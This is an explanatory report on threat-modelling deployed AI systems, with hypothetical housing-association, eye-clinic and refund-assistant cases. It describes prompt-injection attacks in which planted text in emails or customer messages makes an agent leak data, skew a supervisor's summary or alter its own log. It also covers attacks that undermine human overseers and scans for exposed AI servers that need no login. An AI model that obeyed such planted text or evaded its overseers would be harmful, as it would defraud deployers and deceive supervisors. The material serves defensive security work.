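# Socio-technical attack surfaces of deployed AI systems: how operators, infrastructure and users create openings for attack

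## What a socio-technical attack surface is

An attack surface is the set of points at which an attacker could enter a system, influence it or extract something from it. In a deployed AI system, one that an organisation has put to use, only some of those points are in the model. The rest are in the software and accounts around it, the staff who configure and supervise it, and the people who rely on its answers. The surface is socio-technical because it consists of people, rules and technology that affect one another. For example, a rule that makes staff change their passwords every month can lead them to write the passwords on sticky notes.

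A hypothetical housing association uses an AI assistant to handle repair requests. The association is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, whether or not it built the model. It rents a language model from a supplier and writes a system prompt, its standing instructions to the model, about which repairs are urgent and what tenants may claim. Software fetches passages for the model to read from a document store of leases, price lists and past requests. The assistant can use tools to send mail, book a plumber and approve small payments, which makes it an agent, an AI system that takes actions. Each tool works under an account with its own rights. Operators are the people who configure, run, supervise or maintain the system. Users are the tenants and office staff who give the assistant tasks or rely on its output.

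An attack route (security writers usually say "attack vector") is a path or method an attacker uses to reach the system. A threat model is a structured account of what needs protection, from whom, and through which routes an attack could come. The housing association's threat model might include the need to protect tenants' bank details from a fraudster with an ordinary email address, who could attack through messages the assistant reads.

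A trust boundary is a line in a system diagram across which rights or the power to intervene change. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, recently added the power to intervene so that the diagram would show who can correct or stop an AI system as well as who can read or write its data. It uses data flow diagrams to represent such systems and a standard checklist, STRIDE, to sort the threats. Boundaries matter because an attacker gains something by crossing one. For example, the agent that reads a tenant's email has the right to make payments, even though the email itself carries no such right.

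### From software to people

The term "attack surface" came into software security in 2003, when Microsoft's security staff were trying to measure how much safer a new version of Windows was than the old one. Howard (2003), in *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface*, listed 17 kinds of feature that attackers tend to target, including open network connections, services that start by default and enabled user accounts. He weighted each from 0.1 to 1.0 by the threat it posed and calculated a score for each version. Windows 2000 scored 348.9 and Windows Server 2003 scored 173.9. The scores measured exposure, so a high score did not show that any feature had a flaw. Howard compared exposed systems to banks, which are all targets but are not all easy to rob.

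The phrase then spread without an agreed meaning. *Attack Surface Definitions* (Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 644 works and found that 71% used the term without defining it or citing a definition. The definitions it did find fell into six groups, some of which conflict. Under one definition, the attack surface consists only of vulnerabilities that an attacker can reach, so a flawless system has no attack surface. That definition would exclude Howard's banks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps the broad sense, in which the attack surface is the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can *try* to enter, cause an effect or extract data. The broad sense suits testers better, because they have to list the places to look before they know whether anything is wrong there.

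By late 2016 researchers were applying the term "attack surface" to people. In *Panning for Gold*, Edwards, Larson and colleagues studied social engineering, which means deceiving or pressuring a person into giving access or taking an action. They measured how much information software could collect about employees of 13 critical infrastructure companies from public profiles, without contacting anyone. For 12 of the 13 companies, the software found enough to prepare sophisticated email and telephone attacks on staff. These attacks would rely on knowing who worked there and what they had posted about themselves, and would not require a fault in any of the companies' computers.

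Ditz and colleagues extend the idea to the staff who supervise AI systems. They add coercion, bribery and disgruntled employees to the usual technical routes, and they count anything that undermines supervision as an attack route, even if the attacker never enters the network. That seems right for AI, because if a deployer's safety case depends on a person who can stop the system, disabling that person is an attack on the system.

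### Three groups of openings

The openings sort into three groups according to where the attacker gets in.

Operators create some of the openings. For example, a caller posing as the model's supplier could persuade the housing association's administrator to switch off payment approval "for maintenance".

Other openings are in the infrastructure, meaning the software, data stores, accounts and connections around the model. For example, if a test copy of the document store stays online without a password, a stranger could rewrite the price list that the assistant uses.

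Users create the remaining openings. For example, a tenant might follow a link to a copy of the assistant's web page and type in her bank details because the real assistant asked for them last month.

None of the three attacks depends on a mistake by the model. In the second, for example, the assistant may quote the false prices accurately. The groups also overlap, since an office worker who gives the assistant tasks and approves its payments is both a user and an operator. A single attack can also pass through all three groups. The grouping still helps a tester notice when a whole side of the system has gone unexamined.

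### Telling a model flaw from other failures

The remedy depends on the kind of failure. The supplier usually has to fix a fault in the model, while the deployer has to deal with a stolen password. Most cases can be classified by asking whether a better model would have stopped the attack if everything else had stayed the same. "Better" here means better at the model's assigned job, given the same input. Without that limit, the answer would always be yes, because one can imagine a model capable enough to detect a thief using the correct password.

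Some attacks clearly exploit either a flaw in the model or a weakness in the system around it. In late 2022 attackers uploaded a malicious package under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models, and the installer could fetch it instead of the real one. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) recounts that the package collected usernames and files from the machines it reached. Improving a model would not have prevented this. The same survey, from Sandia National Laboratories, also reproduces a well-known laboratory result in which researchers added faint noise to a photograph of a school bus and the model labelled it an ostrich. That error lay in the model itself, and a better model would have labelled the bus correctly.

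*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes two research attacks that succeed although the model responds correctly. In the first, a team altered an image by interfering with its processing on the way to the model. The model correctly labelled the altered image it received, so the fault lay in the infrastructure. In the second, another team got real autonomous cars to stop for "phantom" human figures with no depth. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that the whole system worked as its developers intended, since they had chosen to give priority to human silhouettes. One could reply that a better detector would notice that the figure is flat. Which view is right depends on what job the developers gave the detector, so a tester has to settle that first.

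Asking whether a better model would have prevented the attack works even less well for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material a model reads and the model follows it as an instruction. Suppose a tenant's email to the housing association contains a line telling the agent to send the list of rent arrears to an outside address, and the agent sends it. A better model would have ignored the line, so the answer is yes. But the attack would also have failed if the agent had had no access to the list, or if an operator had read outgoing mail before it was sent. Any one of these changes would have been enough, and calling the incident a "model flaw" identifies only the first.

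It makes sense to ask of each part of the system whether changing it would have stopped the attack, for example by narrowing access or adding a human check. Each change that would have stopped it is a separate finding. The deployer can often act sooner on the findings about access and checking, because it controls the agent's accounts but not the supplier's training.

It is sometimes unclear whether a better model would have prevented an attack. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI risks in critical infrastructure, gives an invented example from an electricity grid. An attacker compromises a source of documents that an AI assistant consults. The assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and a control-room operator, short of time and tired of alarms, accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. A better model might have caught the false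 document if other manuals contradicted it. If the forgery was consistent with everything else in the store, a better model would have had no more basis for rejecting it than the operator had. Thapa and colleagues point out that an ordinary classification would file parts of this event under prompt injection, data poisoning, supply-chain compromise and operator deception. All those labels fit, but none explains why the false advice led to an unsafe switching action.

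### Ordinary intrusion and mathematical attacks

Much academic work on AI security concerns attacks that use the model's gradient, which measures how each small change to the input would shift the output. The attacker computes the gradient to find the change that does the most damage. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers seldom do this. They attack whole systems, of which the model is one component, and use whatever methods are easy.

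Attackers of deployed AI systems face more than a model, as Facebook's defence against spam shows. Before any model judges the content of a post, other layers check whether a script is sending it, whether the account is genuine and whether the account behaves like a person's. A blocked spammer typically cannot tell which layer blocked the post. Most research assumes a much simpler setting, in which the attacker can query a single model without limit and see every verdict. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only 20% included experiments on real machine-learning systems.

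To look for direct evidence of whether real attackers compute gradients, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) used a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake pages that imitate a company in order to steal logins). In July 2022 the detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. The researchers went through about 4,600 of them until they had 100 that might have been deliberate attempts to fool it. These pages used crude tricks such as blurred logos, cropped images, missing company names and "Passwrd" for "Password", and the researchers found no sign of gradients. This is decent evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones, because the sample left out any page that fooled the detector completely. When the researchers presented the work at a conference, they wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" on a slide about whether real attackers compute gradients,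 and they concede that they cannot be certain how attackers made the pages.

Others have built on this argument. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies it to software that watches networks for intruders, where outsiders cannot see the model's gradients and normally cannot send it queries. Smith and Ingram extend it from evading detectors to breaking into AI systems in general. They write that cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical ones, "assuming cyber access".

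Whether ordinary intrusion is easier than attacking the model depends on the deployment, so a tester has to check each time what an outsider can reach. An attacker who can already write to the document store or replace the model file doesn't need gradients, but one who can reach only the chat window has to work through the model or a person. The surrounding system is not always the weaker part, since at Facebook it provides most of the defense.

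The evidence from 2022, however, concerns models that classify things, such as web pages as phishing or genuine. Fooling one of those lets a bad page through, whereas fooling an agent may give the attacker the use of everything the agent can reach. Smith and Ingram warn that language becomes an attack route once models act on it. A malicious request can run commands on a database if the agent is connected to one, or run code if it has a terminal. They cite a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that could have leaked data through the documents supplied to guide the model. Most of their examples are weaknesses that researchers disclosed, so they show that such attacks are possible but not how often criminals use them.

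The reply does not really contradict Apruzzese and colleagues, whose premise was that attackers choose methods that take little effort. Hiding a sentence in an email takes about as little effort as blurring a logo. It requires no gradients or stolen password, only an agent that reads the email. Model-level attacks were rare in practice partly because they were laborious, and some of them no longer are when the target system reads untrusted text and acts on it.

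Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, examine when it is worthwhile to harden a model against attack, given that hardening usually makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost by hardening. They assume that every attack defeats the ordinary model and that the hardened model errs no more often on attacks than on other inputs. If all errors are equally harmful, hardening is worthwhile only when *z* is smaller than *A* × *p*. For example, if the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the hardened model's accuracy must exceed 94.05%. This calculation excludes the cost of training the hardened model. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should design their systems to avoid the problem.

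They also allow that a successful attack may do far more harm than an ordinary mistake. If it does *c* times as much harm, the same equation puts the limit on *z* at *cpA* / (1 − *p* + *cp*). At ten times the harm, the tolerable loss rises from under one point to nearly nine. Giving an agent payment rights and access to a full mailbox raises *c*. The deployer can lower it without changing the model by removing access the agent does not need.

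## How to map an AI system together with its people

To remove the access an agent does not need, a deployer must know what the agent and everyone around it can reach. Security reviewers usually work this out on a data flow diagram, which shows how information moves through a system. Ditz and colleagues put people at the centre of the diagram, though they usually appear at the edges as users of some software. They studied human oversight, in which people monitor an AI system in operation and can correct or stop it. They treated oversight as if it were an IT application so that they could apply the standard threat modelling procedure.

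That procedure has four steps. The analyst describes the system, looks for threats to it, chooses countermeasures and then checks whether anything important is missing. Describing the system means drawing the diagram, listing the ways in and out, and listing what needs protection.

### Drawing the diagram

In a data flow diagram, a rectangle stands for an outside entity, such as a customer. A circle is a process that acts on information, and a double circle is a process that contains smaller ones. Two parallel lines mark a data store. Arrows show information moving, and dashed lines show trust boundaries.

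The oversight diagram has six nodes. Three are rectangles: the users, the superiors (usually the organisation's management) and an external advisory board that issues guidelines. Two are double circles, one for the AI system and one for the software the oversight staff use. An organisation can detail each double circle in a separate, lower-level diagram, which keeps the main one readable. The sixth node is the oversight staff, which has more arrows than any other node. Ditz and colleagues drew it as a process because the staff act on the system.

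The shape used to draw staff affects what the analyst looks for later. In Microsoft's usual version of the STRIDE checklist, the analyst asks all six questions about a process, which is drawn as a circle. For an outside entity, drawn as a rectangle, the analyst asks only whether someone could impersonate it and whether it could deny what it did. Drawing staff as a rectangle therefore leaves four questions unasked.

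The next step is to add the arrows. Users send inputs to the AI system and receive its outputs, and they can also report problems directly to the oversight staff. The AI system sends data about how it is running to the staff, who send back corrections or an order to shut down. The staff pass this data to their own software, which returns advice. They also report to their superiors, who send back instructions, and the board provides guidelines.

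Ditz and colleagues found five trust boundaries. Two of them separate the users from the AI system and from the oversight staff. The other three separate the staff from the AI system, their superiors and the advisory board. No boundary separates the staff from their own software.

Entry points are the places where someone can get in. The oversight model has three: the users' login, the oversight staff's login, and whatever access the superiors have, which may be the authority to give an order rather than a password. It also has three exit points, where information can leave: the AI system's output, the response to a staff login, and the reports to superiors. A login response counts because a stranger may learn from it whether an account exists.

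These lists don't quite match the diagram. Users' reports and the board's guidelines both cross a boundary to reach the staff, but neither is listed as an entry point. A false report could send the staff after the wrong problem, and a forged guideline could change what they let through. Ditz and colleagues do name the board in a summary table of the parts exposed to impersonation. An analyst can catch such gaps by checking that each arrow that crosses a boundary appears on the list of entry points.

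The last list covers assets, the things worth protecting. Two of them, the staff's login details and the users' data, are "physical" in a loose sense. Seven are abstract. Three of these are the usual aims of computer security, namely confidentiality, integrity (data and functions stay correct) and availability. The other four are conditions for effective oversight: the staff understand the AI system, can intervene in it, control their own actions and have the right intentions. Listing intentions lets an analyst record bribery as a threat to an asset. Bribery would have no obvious place in a list of only data and machines.

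Ditz and colleagues also try the procedure on an eye clinic, where an AI system reads retinal scans and suggests diagnoses. The three entry points become four: the patient at the scanner, the scanner's controls, the doctor's workstation and the senior doctors who give instructions. If the system runs on the clinic's network, the network is a fifth. The patient counts because someone could wear contact lenses designed to make the model misread the scan.

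Doctors at the clinic both use the AI system's suggestions and oversee them. A doctor who has acted on a wrong suggestion may have to expose her own mistake to report it. A diagram with one node for each role will hide this overlap between users and overseers unless the analyst also records who fills both roles.

### Finding threats with STRIDE

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg introduced STRIDE in a 1999 Microsoft paper. Each letter stands for a type of threat, and the analyst checks whether each type could occur at each part of the diagram. The eye clinic has a human and a technical example of each of the six types.

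| Threat | Meaning | Through a person | Through technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Acting under a false identity | A doctor gives her remote-access password to someone posing as the clinic's IT support | An intruder captures login details from a badly secured remote connection |
| Tampering | Changing data or behaviour without permission | Someone threatens a doctor into altering a stored result | An attacker alters the model before the clinic receives it |
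| Repudiation | Doing something forbidden without leaving reliable evidence of who did it | A bribed doctor deletes the log entry for a forbidden action | Planted text makes the AI system carry out a forbidden action and change its own log |
| Information disclosure | Reading something without permission | A visitor left alone in a consulting room reads files on the doctor's computer | An intruder reads unencrypted traffic between the doctors and their software |
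| Denial of service | Keeping legitimate users from working | A flood of false complaints keeps the doctors from checking scans | A flood of network traffic cuts the doctors off from their software |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights beyond those granted | A receptionist talks an administrator into giving her a doctor's rights | Malicious software in the scanner exploits a flaw in the clinic's storage to read other patients' files |

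Ditz and colleagues describe only technical attacks for denial of service and elevation of privilege. The false complaints and the persuasive receptionist are additions to their model, and they show why it helps to ask every question about both the machines and the people.

The categories overlap. In the clinic example, Ditz and colleagues discuss a malicious USB device under repudiation and, in the same passage, call its use a tampering attack. This does little harm as long as the analyst lists the threat under at least one category. An hour spent deciding which category is right would be better spent looking for other threats.

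Some recent versions adapt the checklist to AI. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) extends tampering to include contaminating training data, and elevation of privilege to include jailbreaking (getting a model past its restrictions). *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a seventh category for attacks on AI agents, such as prompt injection, and has AI models read the diagram and list the threats. These additions are sensible for the technical side, but they won't help with people who were left off the diagram.

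Once the threats are listed, Ditz and colleagues match each category with countermeasures such as staff training, encryption and red teaming. The remaining step is to check for omissions, which deserves more effort than it usually gets. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study which found that STRIDE was fairly slow and that analysts using it tended to miss threats. It also cites research in which written descriptions of a system and its threats were sometimes more useful than the diagram for judging whether an analysis was complete. A page of plain prose, with a sentence on what each person does, is therefore worth keeping beside the diagram.

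### A worked example: a retailer's refund assistant

A hypothetical online retailer has 40 customer-service staff. Thirty-four of them answer customers, four are supervisors and two administer an AI assistant. The assistant reads customers' messages and order records and can issue refunds of up to £100. For larger refunds, it summarises the case for a supervisor, who approves or refuses them. The system prompt, which contains the refund rules, is in a database that the two administrators can edit. An outside company runs the help desk that resets staff passwords.

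On the diagram, the assistant is a double circle and the tool that pays refunds is a circle. The order records and prompts are data stores, and customers are a rectangle. The service staff, supervisors and administrators are circles, for the reason given above. The help desk should also be a circle, even though it belongs to another company, because its workers decide who gets into the retailer's accounts.

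| People | What they send and receive | Boundary crossed | Openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Send messages and photos; receive replies and refunds | Customer to assistant | Planted text in a message; repeated small claims |
| 34 service staff | Send questions and order notes; receive draft replies | Staff to order records | A stolen login; customer text pasted into an order note |
| 4 supervisors | Receive case summaries; send approvals | Supervisor to refund tool | A misleading summary; a hurried approval |
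| 2 administrators | Send changes to prompts and settings | Administrator to prompt database | A false request to change a rule; a shared password |
| Help desk workers | Receive calls from staff; send new passwords | Outside company to staff accounts | A caller posing as a supervisor |
| Model supplier's staff | Receive messages and order details; send model updates | Retailer to supplier | Misuse of stored messages; an update that nobody tests |
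| Head of customer service | Receives refund totals; sends instructions | Management to supervisors | A forged order to approve refunds faster |

The entry points, which follow from the table, are the customers' message box, the logins for each group of staff, the help desk's telephone line, the supplier's connection and the manager's instructions. The exit points include the assistant's replies, the data sent to the supplier and the refund tool, because money can leave a retailer as well as information. The assets include the cash, the customers' data, the prompts, the staff logins and the supervisors' ability to judge a claim for themselves.

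Suppose a customer claims £400 for a broken television, and text planted in the customer's message distorts the assistant's summary, which tells the supervisor that the damage is clear and the claim meets the rules. On the map, every arrow that reaches the supervisor about this claim comes from the assistant, so the supervisor has nothing to compare the summary with. In the oversight model, by contrast, users can report to the staff directly. The retailer could add another arrow to the supervisor by showing the original message and photo on the approval screen.

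The table doesn't record what enforces the £100 limit. If the limit exists only as a sentence in the system prompt, anyone who can edit the prompt database can raise it, and a customer might get round it with planted text. If the refund tool rejects larger amounts, neither method works. The analyst should write beside each rule which part of the system enforces it. Even a limit in the refund tool applies to one refund at a time, so twelve refunds of £95 would pay out £1,140 without any supervisor seeing them.

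Help desk workers cannot approve a refund, but they can give a caller the password of someone who can. For mapping purposes, they have the same rights as the most powerful account they can reset, though the organisation chart would not show this. If they can reset administrators' accounts, a persuasive caller could gain the access needed to change the refund rules for every customer.

The supervisors show what the full STRIDE checklist turns up when the analyst applies it to people:

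- **Spoofing:** a stranger obtains a supervisor's password from the help desk.
- **Tampering:** planted text changes the summary before the supervisor reads it.
- **Repudiation:** the four supervisors share a login, so nobody can tell who approved a refund.
- **Information disclosure:** the approval screen displays customers' addresses in an open office.
- **Denial of service:** a fraudster submits hundreds of claims for £101, and the supervisors start approving them unread.
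- **Elevation of privilege:** a supervisor going on holiday lends her password to a colleague.

Only the altered summary involves the model. If the analyst had drawn the supervisors as a rectangle, the usual version of STRIDE would have led the analyst to consider only the stolen password and the shared login.

### Attack catalogues and lifecycle lists

An analyst using STRIDE starts from the system and has to imagine the attacks, whereas one using a catalogue starts from attacks that other people have already seen or tried and checks whether each would work on this system.

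MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains the largest catalogue for AI, *ATLAS* (2026). The July 2026 version lists 16 tactics, which are an attacker's aims at different stages, such as getting into a system or stealing data. Each tactic has techniques for achieving it. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly and that a recent project helped to develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques.

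Several of them involve people. Attackers send phishing messages, use stolen accounts and get users to open malicious files. An entry from June 2026 describes the theft of a session cookie, the data that keeps a person logged in to a website. MITRE warns that a cookie belonging to an operator or support agent may let an attacker read private conversations or change an AI agent's settings. At the retailer, a supervisor who stays logged in all day therefore creates an opening even if the help desk never makes a mistake.

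These entries describe what an attacker does to a person. They are less useful for describing the person's working conditions, such as how many refunds a supervisor has to approve in an hour. An analyst could tick off "phishing" and "stolen accounts" for all four supervisors without learning that they approve most claims unread.

ATLAS also grades each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized, and analysts can filter by grade. The filter can mislead them about attacks on people. MITRE grades phishing with deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of a real person's face or voice) as feasible, yet the same entry refers to frauds that reportedly cost companies millions of dollars. This is probably because those criminals deceived employees to get money and were not attacking AI systems. That distinction matters little to the retailer, whose supervisors release money and whose help desk takes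 telephone calls. Analysts should therefore leave the filter off on a first pass through the catalogue.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that lists the ten most serious risks in various kinds of software, publishes a shorter catalogue for language-model applications. It released the current edition in August (OWASP, 2026). SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the top three as prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, rights or independence than its job needs.

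OWASP's ranking reflects the judgement of security practitioners as well as the record of attacks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident numbers alone. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks become public. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if practitioners were overrating the danger. Whatever its rank, prompt injection belongs on the list for the retailer's assistant, because the assistant reads messages from strangers and can pay them money.

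The entries on this list that most involve people are excessive agency, where human approval could have stopped a harmful action, and misinformation, where someone believes a plausible but false output. Since the previous edition, excessive agency has risen from sixth place to third and misinformation from ninth to seventh.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), a separate list for AI agents introduced last December, deals with people more directly. One of its ten categories is "human-agent trust exploitation", in which a confident, polished explanation misleads an operator into approving something harmful. The retailer's case summaries have this problem, and an analyst who had missed it on the diagram would find it here. But a list of ten has to leave most things out, and none of these categories would lead the analyst directly to the help desk.

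Lifecycle lists go through the stages or components of an AI system in turn. Smith and Ingram use five components: models, data, software, the run-time environment (the software and settings in which a model runs) and hardware. They also follow the system from data collection through to operation. This reveals openings that a diagram of the finished system can miss. For example, developers often compress a model to run on cheaper hardware, and researchers have shown that an attacker can prepare a model so that compressing it triggers harmful behaviour. The retailer rents its model and would never see that step, so it would use the list mainly as questions for its supplier. Smith and Ingram mention insiders who might tamper with data, but their five components don't include people, and a supervisor has no obvious place among them.

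Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tested three threat-finding methods designed for AI on a small company's system, which reads customer emails and writes market reports. They compared the results with the nine categories that applied to the system from the 2025 edition of OWASP's list of language-model risks. One method found threats in three categories, and the other two each found threats in four. All three missed supply-chain weaknesses, unsafe handling of the model's output, excessive agency, leaks of the system prompt and misinformation. Seven of the company's developers rated the methods and gave them the lowest marks for finding socio-technical threats.

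The trial covered only one system, and the developers judged the methods from a report without using them. More importantly, the researchers examined only the steps that used AI and the data going in and out of them, which would have excluded many of the people and suppliers before the analysis began. The comparison list also has little about people, and the closest category the researchers could find was excessive agency. The trial is decent evidence that an AI-specific method doesn't make up for leaving people off the map, but it can't show how many human openings the methods would have missed with a fuller map.

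Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues suggest marking where faulty AI output could go, who has to check it or act on it, and where too much trust in it becomes a security problem. This takes a few minutes on the retailer's diagram. The assistant's summary goes to the supervisor, who is the only check on it, and the next arrow leads to the bank.

### Starting from the loss

STPA-Sec starts from the losses that an organisation cannot accept, rather than from a catalogue. William Young and Nancy Leveson developed it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from a method for preventing accidents. After identifying the losses, the analyst draws a diagram of who controls what. Downward arrows show control actions, such as approvals, and upward arrows show feedback, the information that controllers use to decide. Both people and software count as controllers.

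For each control action, the analyst asks how it could lead to a loss. The action might be missing when needed, or taken when it shouldn't be. It might come too early, too late or in the wrong order, or it might stop too soon or go on too long. The analyst then works out how an attacker could cause each of these failures.

Suppose the retailer's unacceptable loss is paying out large sums on false claims. One control action is a supervisor's approval, which is dangerous when the claim is false. To avoid approving a false claim, she would need at least the customer's own words, the photo and the customer's refund history, but the only feedback she gets is the assistant's summary. The analyst can find this weak point without knowing about prompt injection or any other attack. The same exercise shows that the only person controlling refunds under £100 is the head of customer service, who sees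 a total after the money has gone.

This makes STPA-Sec the best of these methods for examining people's decisions, at least in principle. The trial by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues did not include it, so that comparison has yet to be made. STPA-Sec also doesn't supply the known attacks that the catalogues list, so an analyst who has never heard of stolen session cookies won't learn about them from a control diagram. A small deployer probably can't do everything. It could reasonably draw the data flow diagram, apply STRIDE to every person on it, check the result against ATLAS and the OWASP list for agents, and save STPA-Sec for the one or two decisions that could do the most damage.

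### What the map leaves out

All these methods depend on a description of the system, which usually comes from documents and the people who built it. Those people know how the system is supposed to work, but the retailer's staff may do things differently.

Some workers may use unofficial tools. Suppose customer service workers dislike the assistant's stiff replies and paste customers' emails into a free chatbot instead. Customer data now leaves through an exit point that isn't on the diagram. If the workers then copy the chatbot's text into the order notes, which the assistant reads, they also create an entry point.

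Workarounds are harder to see because they use the official equipment. The approval screen might log supervisors out every ten minutes, so they leave one computer logged in and ask whoever is nearest to click "approve". Anyone in the office could then approve a large refund, although the diagram shows only four approvers. Ditz and colleagues describe something similar in hospitals, where short-staffed teams often leave patients alone in consulting rooms with the computers. MITRE notes that organisations often keep the passwords and keys for an agent's tools in poorly protected files for convenience, although safer storage exists.

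Supplier staff are also left off the map, in their case because the retailer has never met them. Its contract names one help desk company, but another firm may answer the calls at night. The contractor who set up the prompt database may still have an account. A single box marked "supplier" can hide dozens of people with very different access rights.

A map that includes everyone can still have boundaries in the wrong places. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) divides a healthcare system into eight zones with trust boundaries between them. It treats data flows between zones as possible attack paths and assumes that flows within a zone are secure because the parts trust one another. This assumption keeps the analysis manageable, but it can miss attacks by insiders, who may never need to leave their zone. If the retailer drew one boundary around all 40 staff, a service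 worker who used a supervisor's open screen would not cross it. Boundaries need to separate people with different access rights, even if they sit at neighbouring desks.

The simplest remedy is to compare the diagram with what happens in practice. An analyst can sit through a shift, including a night shift, and ask the staff what they do when the assistant is slow or a supervisor is away. Staff will answer honestly only if they don't expect punishment, so it helps to promise that the map will record practices and not names. The analyst can also check the list of accounts. If 57 accounts can open the refund screen and the retailer employs 40 service staff, at least 17 accounts need an explanation.

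The analyst can also take ten recent refunds, including a couple that went wrong, and work with the people who handled them to trace each one from the customer's message to the bank. The analyst then adds any person, tool or shortcut missing from the diagram and asks the STRIDE questions about it too.

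## How to find openings in the deployment infrastructure

The finished map shows the machines, databases and connections that the staff know about. A tester then has to compare it with what a stranger on the internet can reach, which may include a forgotten test server.

Before starting, the tester needs written permission that names the systems to test. The retailer from the previous section can give permission for its own servers, but probably not for its model supplier's. The tester then lists every address and interface that an outsider can reach and checks which of them require a login. Next, the tester finds out where the deployer keeps its prompts, documents and chat logs, who can change them, and whether a change would leave a record.

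### Listing every address and interface

Programs send each other requests through an application programming interface, or API. Each kind of request goes to its own address, called an endpoint. The retailer's refund assistant might have one endpoint for sending a message, another for fetching an order and a third for searching old chats. There may be dozens of endpoints behind a single chat window, and a developer can forget to protect any of them.

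A tester can start with the developers' documentation, then check the bills from cloud companies, which still include charges for forgotten servers. Shodan and FOFA, which are search engines for internet-connected machines, show what outsiders can already look up. Searching them for the company's name can miss services that have no domain name, so the tester also needs the numerical addresses from the deployer's cloud accounts. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) used FOFA to find 320,102 publicly reachable services running 15 common AI programs, and more than 210,000 of them had no valid domain name.

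Finding out what is running at an address takes more than one request. In *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) used three stages. They first checked whether the ports (numbered channels for network traffic) that popular AI programs normally use were open. If one was, they sent an ordinary web request and looked for a reply typical of a particular program, such as "Ollama is running" from Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own machine. They then asked for details of the models, and counted a server as an exposed AI service only if it supplied those details.

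This procedure confirmed one exposed Ollama server among 281.9 million devices. The devices were mostly routers, which seldom run language models, and Xie and colleagues warn against drawing any conclusion about the wider internet from this result. The stages are still a good routine for a tester, since an open port shows only that some program is listening.

AI servers often end up on the internet by accident. Hou and colleagues blame programs designed for a trusted local machine, which people then run in shared or networked settings without adding protection. They also describe Ollama as public by default, but *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that, according to Ollama's documentation, a new installation accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. However, Ollama's local API requires no login, so an operator who opens it to the network, perhaps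 to let a colleague try a model, gives access to everyone who can reach that network.

### Checking what answers without a login

The tester should try each endpoint without logging in, then from an ordinary user's account, and then from that account while requesting another person's records. The last test matters because some systems verify a user's identity without checking which records that user is allowed to see.

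Reading the responses is also important, because a page that anyone can load may contain only a login form, and an endpoint's error message may still reveal information.

Hou and colleagues' study from May 2025 shows how much the answer depends on the program. They drew a random sample of servers for each one and sent requests without logging in. These are the results for five of the programs, with between 362 and 384 servers in each sample:

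| Program | Use | Services found | Share of sample that answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Running language models | 155,423 | 80.5% |
| Open WebUI | Chatting with models in a browser | 37,242 | 0.5% |
| Jupyter Notebook | Writing and running code in a browser | 24,531 | 14.0% |
| Gradio | Building demonstration pages | 9,729 | 16.2% |
| vLLM | Running models for many users at once | 6,077 | 2.8% |

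An estimated 43% or so of the services found across all 13 programs in this part of the study answered without a login, based on each program's rate weighted by its number of services. Ollama accounts for roughly 94% of those, so the average is a poor guide to the other programs. Deployers using Open WebUI had much less reason to worry than those who had put Ollama on the internet.

A server's response can also mean several things. About 75% of the sampled Ollama servers listed their models for a stranger, and 57% responded to requests for text. The endpoint for deleting a model responded on 28%, but Hou and colleagues say they sent only harmless, read-only requests, so this figure shows only that the endpoint was reachable, not that a stranger could have deleted a model.

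A count of services is not a count of organisations. In one case, 6,206 services shared a domain name and two IP addresses. Hou and colleagues think someone had copied the same setup many times.

More recent counts use different methods, so they can't show whether the share without a login has risen or fallen since then. The security company Censys found that AI infrastructure exposed on the internet grew by 63% in nine months, while exposed industrial control systems grew by 4%, according to *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026). An exposed service may still have a good login, so this growth doesn't necessarily mean that more services lack one.

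In September, researchers at Mysterium VPN, which sells privacy software, reported 36,769 exposed AI endpoints. Only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, a login that the web server requires before it sends anything, according to Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*. The other 98% were not necessarily open to anyone, because many programs send every visitor a page and require the password there. Hou and colleagues, for example, could find all 381 Open WebUI servers in their sample but got answers from only two.

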